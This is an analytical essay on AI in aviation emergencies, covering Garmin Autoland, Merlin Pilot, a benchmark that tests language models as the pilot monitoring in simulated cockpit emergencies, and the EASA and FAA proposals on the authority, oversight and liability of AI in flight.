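One successful landing confirms that the system can work outside a test. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* notes that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only in the February before the landing, so the system worked as a retrofit. The evidence is limited, though, because two pilots were watching and one success in one attempt statistically rules out only a success rate below 5 per cent.

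### Who decides that the pilot is unfit

Autoland uses the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's movements to infer whether the pilot is conscious, and it can be wrong. It may judge a capable pilot incapacitated because he or she is struggling with a mask and a checklist and doesn't respond in time, or it may miss that a pilot who responds to the check is too confused from lack of oxygen to fly.

A capable crew who disagree with Autoland can take back control by pressing one button. This is a much better arrangement than on the 737 MAX, where MCAS kept overriding the pilots. But the button also works for someone who is unfit to fly. Franklin says that pilots can take back control if they recover enough to land, but the software cannot confirm that they have recovered, and people who lack oxygen often feel fine. Garmin worried more about frightened passengers, and designed a touchscreen for talking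 to controllers that keeps passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button.

Garmin designed Autoland to work without the pilots, so a capable crew that leaves it engaged is in an awkward position. According to The Air Current, the flight manual supplement for the King Air does not mention that Autoland cannot go around. Suppose a snowplough had moved onto the runway when the aircraft was 200 feet up, descending at 600 feet a minute. The pilots would have had 20 seconds to see it, realise that the software would land anyway, and take over. The Air Current expects that they would almost certainly have been blamed if they had failed.

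A capable crew also changes the comparison behind the certification. Suppose Autoland loses one aircraft in 100, and healthy pilots would lose one in 1,000 after the same loss of pressure. Autoland would greatly improve the odds for an unconscious pilot, but it would make a crash ten times as likely for a healthy crew, unless they noticed its mistakes in time. The Colorado crew may still have been right to let Autoland fly, since cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained failure could have made flying by hand much riskier than in this example. The approved manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the captain's emergency authority allows exceptions.

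### Could a less provable system start here?

Systems that take control only as a last resort are an attractive place to introduce AI that nobody can prove correct, because a learned component with a mediocre success rate could still save lives if the aircraft would otherwise crash. It might also handle some of the cases that Autoland cannot, such as an unconscious pilot in an aircraft with a failed engine. Straub told NBAA (2021), a business aviation association, that future systems would be "capable of making more complex decisions", though he was referring to better connections and more information, not machine learning.

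Autoland is only a partial precedent. Regulators are known to have accepted lower reliability from a system with conventional logic, but there is no public evidence that they accepted software whose behaviour its makers could not explain. The lower standard also leaves out the risk to people on the ground. A pilotless aircraft that flies on until its fuel runs out may come down in open country, as the Learjet did, whereas a system that diverts to an airport may steer the aircraft towards a city.

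The trigger would need much stronger proof than the controller. If nine in ten flights with an unconscious pilot now end in a crash, a learned system that lost one in five of the aircraft it took over would prevent seven crashes for every ten such flights. But if it also took over 40 flights whose pilots could fly, and none of them intervened, it would lose eight of those aircraft. A simple, verified trigger and a cancel button could reduce the danger. Even so, the only recorded takeover by Autoland in service was of an aircraft whose pilots could fly.

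Emergency systems also tend to spread beyond their original purpose. In 1998 the American manufacturer Cirrus introduced a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft, and it credits the device with saving 270 lives. Pilots criticised some of their peers for using it when they could conceivably have landed normally, but its use has since become ordinary. This is probably good for safety, because a parachute's limits are easy to understand. But each time a capable crew chose to rely on an unproven AI, the argument for having accepted that AI would weaken. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of normal flight, does not claim the exemption and aims to meet the full standards for small aircraft and automatic landing. A regulator could restrict a less provable system to cases where the pilot is unconscious, but the captain would still have the legal authority to break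 that restriction in an emergency.

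## Merlin Pilot and language models: AI meant to take the pilot's decisions

Garmin's Autoland takes command when the pilot cannot fly. Merlin, an American company, is building Merlin Pilot to work alongside a healthy pilot, and hopes eventually to fly aircraft with nobody aboard. Merlin Pilot uses machine learning to understand air traffic controllers, which is very different from deciding what to do after an engine bursts. Other researchers have started to test language models directly on emergencies. These models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, and they can operate software as well as answer questions.

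### What the safety pilot authorises

A reporter flew with Merlin Pilot in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*. A mock controller radioed instructions, which the system interpreted with a language-processing model and answered in a synthetic voice. The test pilot then said "Authorize", and the aircraft turned to its new course. He kept his hands off the controls during take-off, and the system later flew the approach and landing in a slight crosswind.

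Most of Merlin Pilot is probably conventional automation. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a presentation by Merlin's certification manager, called the Caravan equipment an "Advanced Autopilot and Communication System". The system controls pitch, roll, yaw and engine power, follows a route, talks on the radio, and checks the flaps and trim before take-off. Its autopilot uses gain scheduling, in which engineers decide in advance how strongly it should respond in different flight conditions. When Merlin (2026) announced progress towards certification in August, it mentioned machine learning only in connection with speech and language, though the company may use it elsewhere too.

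The main danger from that function is a misheard instruction, such as a turn to heading 150 instead of 050. The pilot's authorisation is a good safeguard against this, because the pilot heard the same transmission and can compare it with the turn the system proposes. It would be a weaker safeguard for a choice of diversion airport, because the pilot would have to repeat much of the system's work on fuel, weather and runways to know whether the choice was sensible.

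Matt George, Merlin's chief executive, describes a more ambitious system in *Physical AI and the Future of Flight* (2026), writing that Merlin Pilot "can reason through missions and contingencies". None of the functions Trank listed involves choosing an airport or deciding whether to shut down an engine. Merlin may have added such functions since 2024, but neither CNN's flight nor the August announcement provides evidence of them.

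George (2026), in *Why Aviation Is the Hardest Physical AI Problem*, also claimed that data from every flight feeds back into the system and improves it. Such updating conflicts with certification unless Merlin freezes each version before use and provides new evidence for each retrained version. George accepted that a company must certify such a system and that demonstrations are not enough.

### Hundreds of flights and a late schedule

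Merlin claims "hundreds of autonomous flights", but its announcement did not give an exact number or the number of times a safety pilot took over. According to AIN's *Merlin’s Autonomous C-130J Passes Critical Design Review* (2026), Merlin also flew unmodified aircraft, both for cargo flights in New Zealand and to collect data on the KC-135, a military tanker. Those flights could not have tested the system.

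If Merlin Pilot had made 500 flights with the same software and no takeovers, that would support a claim that pilots need to take over on fewer than about one flight in 170. This would be a good result for a prototype, but it would show almost nothing about rare emergencies.

Merlin is seeking approval for the Caravan system from New Zealand's aviation authority, in coordination with the FAA. George told Popular Science (*The Air Force plans to test an AI copilot*) that no regulator had previously issued a certification basis, the framework for a later approval, for a system with a machine-learned element. In August 2026 the company passed the review stage that checks whether its flight control and communication software met its requirements in testing. It also agreed with the authority on what evidence would show that the language-processing part is safe. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification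 Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) treats this as a significant milestone. Merlin must still produce that evidence, but the agreement may be useful to other developers because traceability fits learned software so badly.

Later that month, Merlin also received a certificate that allows its engineers to approve certain design changes. AVweb's *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* notes that the certificate applies to the company as an engineering organisation, not to an aircraft programme.

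The work has taken much longer than Merlin planned in 2024.

| Project | Trank's schedule in October 2024 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the Caravan system | Last quarter of 2025 | Final stages of certification still ahead in August 2026 |
| KC-135 demonstration flights | Last quarter of 2025 | Merlin still working on integration in June 2026 |
| C-130J demonstration flights | Third quarter of 2025 | No date announced by November 2026 |

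Merlin's contract with US Special Operations Command for autonomous flight on the C-130J, a four-engine military transport, could be worth up to $105 million. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*, notes that this is a ceiling, not the amount already awarded. The latest order, for $8.9 million, will pay for simulated flights and for tests of how the system responds to equipment failures and other abnormal conditions. Merlin has not yet installed the equipment on an aircraft.

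A successful C-130J flight would not show that the system meets civil standards. Trank explained that military authorities can allow a design that does not meet a requirement if they accept the risk, and that they approve aircraft for particular missions. Civil certification is less flexible because it protects the public across many kinds of operation.

Merlin does not propose to remove the crew soon, and its technology chief describes the plan as "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit" in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026). But a system that replaces a co-pilot would also have to replace the co-pilot's judgment in emergencies. AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft* lists handling failures and unusual conditions among the things Merlin must still demonstrate for commercial use.

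### Twelve language models and 73 emergencies

Language models are better candidates for that kind of judgment, because they have learned from text about almost everything, including aircraft accidents. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them in a simulated cockpit. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring, who reads instruments and operates switches while another pilot flies. Yuan and colleagues left out the flying partly because earlier studies had found that language models predicted flight paths more slowly than conventional programs, and less well when the aircraft was manoeuvring hard.

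The 73 tasks came from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. They included restarting an engine, dealing with an electrical fire, and extending landing gear that had failed to come down. Each model could read instruments, change settings and look up the weather, but it had no checklist or emergency procedure to consult. To succeed, it had to leave every relevant control and system in the right state without ever breaking a safety rule. Restoring power before a fire was out counted as a violation even if the model corrected it later.

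Each model attempted each task three times. These are the results for the four most successful models and the least successful one.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks on which all three attempts succeeded | Attempts with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
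| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

The best model, from OpenAI, succeeded every time on 39 tasks, but in only 42 of its 102 attempts at the other 34. In 54 of its 60 failed attempts, it broke no safety rule but left something undone.

Across all 12 models, two-thirds of the failed attempts achieved the critical outcomes, such as a running engine, but missed a less important step. Judging by the success rates alone would therefore overstate the likely consequences in flight. Still, about one attempt in five missed at least one critical outcome.

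Yuan and colleagues then read all 557 failed attempts by four of the models. The most common problem, in 54 per cent of them, was inconsistency. The model left out a step it had carried out in another attempt at the same kind of emergency, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, and gave no reason. In 39 per cent, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. DeepSeek's model, for example, left a standby battery off while restoring power after a fire because the fire procedure had switched it off. Other failures came from misreading the situation. One model treated an active electrical fire warning as left over from a fire that had already gone out.

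These results compare the models only with one another, so 72.6 per cent could be better or worse than a typical pilot would score under the same rules. A pilot would normally have a checklist, which should prevent many omissions. But the models had an advantage no pilot has, because the simulated cockpit changed only when the model changed a control. A fire could not spread, and the aircraft could not lose height, while the model computed its next action.

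Giving the models the handbook might well raise their scores. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) built an adviser at Stanford University that does this. It combines live data from a flight simulator with the weather, searches the aircraft's manuals and aviation rules for relevant passages, and gives them to a language model, which recommends what to do. They demonstrated it on a screen and in virtual reality. Such an adviser could remind a crew of a forgotten step, but it has no passage to retrieve for an emergency that the manuals don't cover.

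### Why the handbook cannot test improvisation

The manufacturers had anticipated all 73 emergencies, so the test did not measure how well the models cope with the unforeseen. The researchers could mark the answers only because a written procedure already existed for each emergency. This would be true even for a model that had never seen the handbooks. The handbooks are public, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included them. They reply that knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out, and the inconsistent results support them.

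This way of marking would also penalise good improvisation. A test that treated written procedures as always right would have failed the crew of Qantas 32 for refusing to pump fuel towards a leak. In the benchmark, by contrast, models that gave reasons for not following a procedure were wrong by definition, and their reasons were often plausible in general but unsuitable for the particular aircraft.

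An AI in command would need to distinguish emergencies where the handbook procedure is right from those where it is wrong for the damage. An AI that always followed the handbook would offer little that conventional software could not, but one that departed from it whenever it found a plausible reason would turn some routine emergencies into accidents. A better test would include similar emergencies of both kinds and have experienced pilots judge the decisions. It would be much harder to build than a test based on handbooks, because the judges would sometimes disagree and a simulator would have to predict the results of actions that no one had planned for. But it would come closer to measuring what the AI is supposed to contribute.

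### Advice under time pressure

Designers can let a language model advise without giving it authority. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, shares its name with a decision routine taught to airline crews: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the software helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at an EASA conference in September 2026. Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that the crew should be able to trace the software's reasoning.

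That describes who has authority, but not necessarily who decides in practice. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulator that gave a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though other instruments showed it was healthy, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. They also missed roughly half of the automation failures that came without an alert. Pilots who have to check advice against other evidence may therefore believe they have done so when they have drawn their conclusion from the advice itself.

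The form of the advice matters too. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder reported a study in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with ice building up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no special help, nine had a display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a display that gave commands. Both displays improved performance when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no special help, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

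The groups were small, and neither experiment involved a language model. But the experiments suggest that bad advice does most harm in unfamiliar situations, which is also where an AI is most likely to give it. An adviser that explains its uncertainty, as FOR-DEC AI is meant to, resembles the display that showed only the icing condition. It could act more like the command display in an emergency, when the crew have time to read only the first recommendation.

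The effect on safety depends on how many of the adviser's errors the crew catch. Suppose it is wrong in one emergency in 20. If crews catch nine out of ten of these errors, they follow bad advice in one emergency in 200. If they have little time and catch only one in five, they follow bad advice in one emergency in 25, which makes the adviser nearly as dangerous as a commander with the same error rate.

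A developer who treats such a system as only advisory is therefore making an assumption about pilots, as Boeing did with MCAS. In a report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explained that present safety arguments rely on transferring authority from the machine to a person. They warned that the person's understanding of the aircraft's condition may differ from the machine's model of it. A crew that doesn't clearly understand the aircraft's condition has little basis for rejecting a confident recommendation.

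How well a crew can check an adviser's recommendations depends largely on time. The crew of Qantas 32 could have checked them against their instruments and the view from the cabin. The captain of US Airways 1549 would have had almost no time to judge a recommendation to turn back. Crews can also be too sceptical, like those that dismissed genuine stall warnings before the Air France 447 accident. Developers would have to measure how often pilots accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, using pilots who do not know in advance which they will get.

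### From general ability to safe flight

Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, who worked on both LeRAAT and the networks for ACAS Xu, told CNN that newer AI-assisted systems are designed to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than traditional automation that follows fixed rules. He called this a promising way to improve safety, but said the industry has "a long way to go to further harden the technology" and earn the trust it needs. His description of what the systems are designed to do is not yet evidence that they can do it.

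One reason for optimism is that language models keep improving at many tasks, and models newer than those in the benchmark may already do better. A model that can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming might also manage an aircraft emergency. Yuan and colleagues' results give some support to this, since the models' success rates on the same tasks ranged from 12 to 73 per cent.

But general ability helped much less in emergencies where general knowledge pointed to the wrong action. In four kinds of emergency, at least three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined gave the same type of mistaken reason for departing from the handbook. Among all 12 models, those with an overall success rate 10 percentage points higher did only about 4 points better, on average, on the 20 tasks from these emergencies, but about 14 points better on 20 other tasks that the weakest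 models had found equally hard. The best model succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts at the first group and 80 per cent at the second.

Fluent language can hide the same weakness. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as air traffic controllers in conversations with pilots. Giving the models an example transcript made eight of them sound more like real controllers but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. The largest openly available model performed worst overall. The paper concludes that current language models should stay outside the control loop, although they could draft routine messages or help with training.

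Defenders of AI can reply that regulators already infer safety from general ability when they license pilots. An examiner cannot inspect a pilot's brain or test every emergency. Regulators rely on written tests and simulator checks, and they assume that the same skills will help in situations the examiner never thought of. Requiring a proof of correct behaviour from an AI, when no pilot could provide one, looks like a double standard.

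The strongest answer is that pilots who passed those checks have a long safety record, and language models have none. The checks also rely on qualities that examiners can take for granted in a person. A pilot who can deal with an electrical fire one day will probably not leave out a main step the next for no apparent reason, but the models often did so from one attempt to the next.

Pilots' errors also differ from one person to the next, so one pilot can often catch another's mistake. Copies of the same model would share its misconceptions across a whole fleet. Using models from different companies would help only partly, because several models in the benchmark made the same mistakes for the same reasons. Three such models voting on whether to leave the standby battery off might all choose the same wrong answer.

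## The EASA and FAA proposals: rules for AI with authority over flight

EASA would treat a language model that recommends a diversion airport differently from one that flies the aircraft there. Its proposals, none of which is in force yet, classify an AI system by its authority and by how much harm its failure could do. The first draft rules leave out AI whose failure could be catastrophic, although a later discussion paper considers aircraft with no pilot.

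### Who decides and who can intervene

EASA has extended its guidance one level at a time in concept papers. Aviation Today (2021) reported the first, on Level 1 systems, which help people make decisions. The second (EASA, 2024) added Level 2 systems, which make decisions automatically while a person oversees them. A third paper, in June 2026, extended the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation.

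Concept papers are not law. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the June paper, explains that they let manufacturers and airlines start preparing years before any rule becomes mandatory.

The main levels below follow the summary that EASA (2026) gave to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The sub-levels come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

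| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | People | No AI decision to correct |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | The person | The person, by ignoring it |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | The person | The person, by rejecting the advice |
| 2A | Makes some decisions and acts on them to help a person reach a goal | The AI, within limits | The person, at any moment |
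| 2B | Does the same as part of a team, sharing the goal and an understanding of the situation | The AI and the person | The person, at any moment |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | The AI | A person at a distance, when alerted |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | The AI | Nobody |

Merlin's system was close to Level 1B, because its test pilot had to say "Authorize" before the aircraft turned. The agents on the X-62A flew the aircraft while safety pilots could disengage them, as at Level 2. An AI that took over from an unconscious pilot, as Garmin's conventional Autoland does, would be at Level 3B if nobody else could fly the aircraft.

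A crew that has the right to intervene may still be unable to do so. The crews of the 737 MAX could override MCAS at any moment, but two of the three crews that faced the fault lost the aircraft. A learned controller that stabilised a damaged airliner might qualify as Level 2 because the crew could switch it off. But it would give too many commands a second for the crew to check each one, and they might be unable to fly without it.

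EASA told the conference that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and it wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The answer should also determine the level assigned to the system. If tests showed that crews could not take over in time, it would be safer to assess the system as Level 3, regardless of any override described in the design documents.

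### NPA 2025-07 and learning assurance

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take into account the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI, though those requirements do not apply directly to aircraft.

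The NPA covers Levels 1 and 2 and sets general standards for all of aviation. A second proposal will connect these standards to the existing rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. Public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. When Ryan checked in September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

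For machine learning, the framework centres on learning assurance. Developers declare the operational design domain, collect data that represent it, keep the test data separate from the training data, and train the network. They then measure how well it handles new examples, install it on the aircraft's computer, and verify it again, because converting a network for different hardware can change its outputs.

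Christensen and colleagues describe this as a W-shaped process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. The W adds a second V for the data and the learning.

Developers must also provide a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on how much worse the network should perform on new data than it did in testing. If a runway detector misses one image in 1,000 during testing and the bound allows for one more miss per 1,000, the developers can claim that it will miss at most two images per 1,000 in service, at the confidence level they chose for the calculation. The claim assumes that the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. This is reasonable for ordinary approaches, but an unforeseen emergency can change the mix.

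A system can perform well on average and still perform poorly in part of its domain, so EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one suggested method. Developers divide every parameter into bands, which splits the domain into boxes, and check each box for enough data and stable behaviour. Each added parameter multiplies the number of boxes, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

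According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An investigator may be unable to trace a bad output to a requirement, but can at least check whether the aircraft was in conditions the developers had declared and tested. This is useful after an accident, but beforehand it justifies trust only to the extent that the domain describes every relevant condition.

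EASA also sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them, as Werner and colleagues point out. Companies can therefore use better methods as they appear, but two companies could offer very different evidence for the same objective.

### The cap on criticality and the bar on online learning

EASA told Halldale, for the trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*, that its proposal "deliberately sets boundaries". The proposal would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and would not allow safety-related ones to keep learning in service.

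120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone operators, reports that the draft rules exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn online, and hybrids of different AI techniques where the safety impact is high. Developers sort the effects of failure into five hazard classes and assign an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. There is no AL1, the strictest level, which would presumably have applied to the excluded catastrophic failures.

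The cap rules out a neural network with sole control of an airliner's ailerons, because its failure could destroy the aircraft. A developer can still use a network on the flight deck by adding conventional monitors and a backup, so that its failure only makes the aircraft abandon an approach. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting a runway or other traffic from camera images among the uses of AI for aircraft in flight. In these roles, AI supplies information, and people or conventional software decide what to do with it.

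There is a strong practical reason for the bar on online learning. If a thousand aircraft learned separately, regulators would soon have to oversee a thousand different controllers, none quite the same as the one they had approved. EASA wants developers to retrain on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented change. Monitoring in service would then show whether performance was deteriorating. Retraining on the ground works for gradual changes, such as new runway lighting, but it cannot help an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail.

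It is less clear which systems the bar would apply to. Waller gives EASA's definition of AI as technology that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as decisions. The neural network on NASA's F-15 probably meets this definition. The simplest control law on the F/A-18 might not, because it adjusted only a few numbers using equations that engineers had written by hand. Both changed the controller's behaviour in flight, and both could make the aircraft oscillate. If the simpler law fell outside the definition, it would still have to meet the ordinary software standard, which is poorly suited to such controllers.

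### Issue 03: oversight without a pilot aboard

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft covers more kinds of AI than the previous issue, including reinforcement learning, and extends the guidance to Level 3. The person using a Level 3 system may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two ways of overseeing these systems. With remote oversight, a person on the ground intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system takes the place of the human overseer.

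Remote oversight has the weaknesses of an airline handover, and it also depends on a radio link that can fail. One person could perhaps supervise ten aircraft if their problems were rare and unrelated, but an ash cloud or a satellite navigation failure could affect all ten at once.

Delegated oversight avoids the delay. It resembles run-time assurance, since a separate system monitors the AI and intervenes when something goes wrong. If engineers write the overseer as conventional software, it can check only for dangers they have specified. If they train it as a neural network, it might recognise a wider range of problems, but someone must then show that the overseer itself is reliable. Training the two systems on different data would help, but it would not make their mistakes independent, because an emergency missing from one dataset may well be missing from the other.

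The arrangement also has to fit Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for effective oversight of high-risk systems by natural persons, and a machine overseer is not one. EASA could argue that people exercise oversight by designing the overseer, setting its limits and reviewing its performance. It has some freedom in how it applies the Act's requirements, because they apply to aviation only through aviation law. But a person who approved a monitor two years earlier is not overseeing today's flight in the ordinary sense.

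The blog reports that, in Issue 03, EASA considers artificial general intelligence beyond what anyone can now certify. EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. This could permit a language model that helps crews find the right page of a manual, but would rule out one acting as captain, the role where its broad knowledge might matter most.

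None of this seems likely to produce a pilotless airliner soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035 and no Level 3B systems until 2050. These secondhand dates are surprising, given that a draft rule already covers Level 2, unless EASA expects its first applicants to take nearly a decade.

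### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which developers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation. Evidence gathered before a flight still applies to a frozen system during the flight. For a system that keeps learning, regulators would need continuing evidence, or a proof that no permitted change could make it unsafe.

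EASA makes the same division, but its draft excludes online learning, while the FAA's roadmap treats it as a separate problem for which methods have yet to be developed. The roadmap proposes no rules. It favours starting with uses where failure would do little harm and applying the experience to more critical ones.

That plan is attractive, but experience at low criticality may not resolve the questions that arise at high criticality. Ten years of a language model reading weather reports aloud would provide little evidence about whether it should be allowed to shut down an engine.

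The roadmap also relies on the "safety continuum", the FAA's practice of demanding less proof where fewer people are at risk. For the simplest class of small aeroplane, a 2011 FAA circular allowed a catastrophic failure condition with a probability of about one in a million per flight hour, a thousand times the figure for airliners, and software at level C instead of level A. Part of the reasoning was that cheaper certification would put more safety equipment into these aircraft, whose accidents mostly had causes other than such failures.

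By the earlier arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. A few prototypes could not fly that many hours, but a fleet of several thousand aircraft could within a few years. These aircraft are a much more promising place to introduce an AI pilot than large airliners, and there is already a legal precedent.

Both regulators rely on industry for the detailed methods. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2021 they published a statement of concerns about existing methods. Workshop slides from June 2026 by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, listed the standard as planned for publication at the end of the year.

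The standard would give companies an agreed way to meet objectives that EASA has left general. Until it appears, each applicant has to negotiate with the regulator over what evidence to provide, as Merlin did in New Zealand. A standard can specify what records to keep and how to check a data set, but not how to measure performance in emergencies that nobody has imagined, because no method for that exists.

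### Pilots' unions and public opinion

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations across Europe, objects to graded authority itself. It told Halldale that people "must remain the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system and considers software unsuitable if nobody can follow its reasoning.

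ECA argues on technical grounds that an AI at the limits of its operational design domain may stop giving answers, or invent them without telling the pilot. The language models in the cockpit benchmark behaved in a related way, departing from correct procedures for plausible but mistaken reasons. This is a good reason not to give such a model control of an engine.

It does not justify reserving every decision for people. The flight computers on modern airliners already block some pilot commands that would stall the wings. Most pilots accept this, so a machine can have limited authority over flight. The remaining objection is to machines whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough, and it is weaker where a simple, verified system limits what the AI can do.

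The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in North America, insists on at least two pilots in every airliner cockpit, as American airline rules already require. This demand does not address what the software may decide. An airline could keep two pilots and still give an AI authority to stabilise a damaged aircraft. The second pilot would remain available to help with slower decisions, such as where to land.

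But two pilots are not always enough. On Air France 447, both copilots were awake, trained and at the controls, and neither recovered the aircraft. The research that EASA commissioned could not show that one pilot with today's automation would be as safe as two, which supports ALPA's position for now. Defending it as a permanent rule would also require arguing that no future system could do the second pilot's work.

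EASA responds to demands for complete predictability by saying that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. The blog describes the aim as "bounded and managed uncertainty", in which developers define where the system may operate, limit what it can do there, and monitor it in service. Merlin's plan to begin as a co-pilot rests on similar reasoning. The approach is realistic about learned systems and stricter than the way examiners license human pilots. But people set the boundary by describing conditions in advance, so the approach manages uncertainty about known conditions much better than uncertainty about unknown ones.

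EASA also studied which uses of AI aviation professionals would accept, in 2024 and 2025. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that they accepted AI for analysis and assistance, but wanted clear rules on responsibility and a way to intervene when automated systems made important decisions. EASA is preparing a similar survey of the public, with five scenarios that include landing drones, taxiing aircraft between runway and terminal, and predicting maintenance faults. None of them covers whether passengers would want an AI to fly a crippled airliner if it were more likely than the crew to save them. That question would be harder to explain but more relevant to the trade-off.

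### Who is responsible when no pilot decides

At Levels 1 and 2, people formally remain responsible. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* describes EASA's draft as leaving responsibility with the end user at all times. This is clear but can be unfair, because a pilot may have had ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation that took the software a million calculations. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

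At Level 3 there may be no end user to hold responsible. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific conference recommends that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible in advanced automation, but it does not answer the question.

Compensation is probably the easiest part. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention already makes the airline liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, up to a set limit, without proof of fault. A family could claim from the airline whether a pilot or an AI had made the decision. The airline could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

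That second claim could be difficult. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove one. But in many cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Developers of an AI that failed in an unforeseen emergency would have an obvious reason to use this defence.

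Deciding who is to blame is harder than deciding who pays. If a captain makes a reckless decision, a court can examine what the captain knew and intended. If an AI makes one, it cannot lose a licence or go to prison. The engineer who chose its training data may have had no reason to expect the decision, and the airline may have operated the AI as instructed. The FAA's roadmap recommends treating AI as a tool, not a person, which at least prevents a company from passing responsibility to its software. Regulators would still have to name an accountable person or organisation before the first flight.

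The hardest issue is the captain's authority to break the rules in an emergency. An AI in command would need some equivalent, or it might keep out of closed airspace while its fuel ran out. Its developers could list which rules it may break and when, but the list would have the same gaps as any other set of requirements. Or they could let the AI judge for itself, but then someone would have to accept responsibility for decisions that nobody had approved in advance. A remote supervisor could accept that responsibility when there was time to ask.

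### Net safety benefit and the functions it leaves out

One proposal in Issue 03 directly addresses the trade-off. Certification usually considers what happens when a system fails and gives little credit for accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes that a special board within the agency could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system has a demonstrated net safety benefit. The board could not do this where failure would be catastrophic, and no system could fall below a minimum level.

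Steps between assurance levels vary in size. Under DO-178C, conventional software must meet 69 objectives at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Moving from B to C therefore removes seven objectives, while moving from C to D removes 36. Learned components will have different objectives, so these numbers only illustrate how uneven the steps can be.

The proposal also appears to change only how carefully a company must develop the system. A hazardous failure would still have to happen less than about once in 10 million hours. The proposal is therefore much weaker than the inequality in the first section, which compared all the disasters an AI would prevent with all those it would cause.

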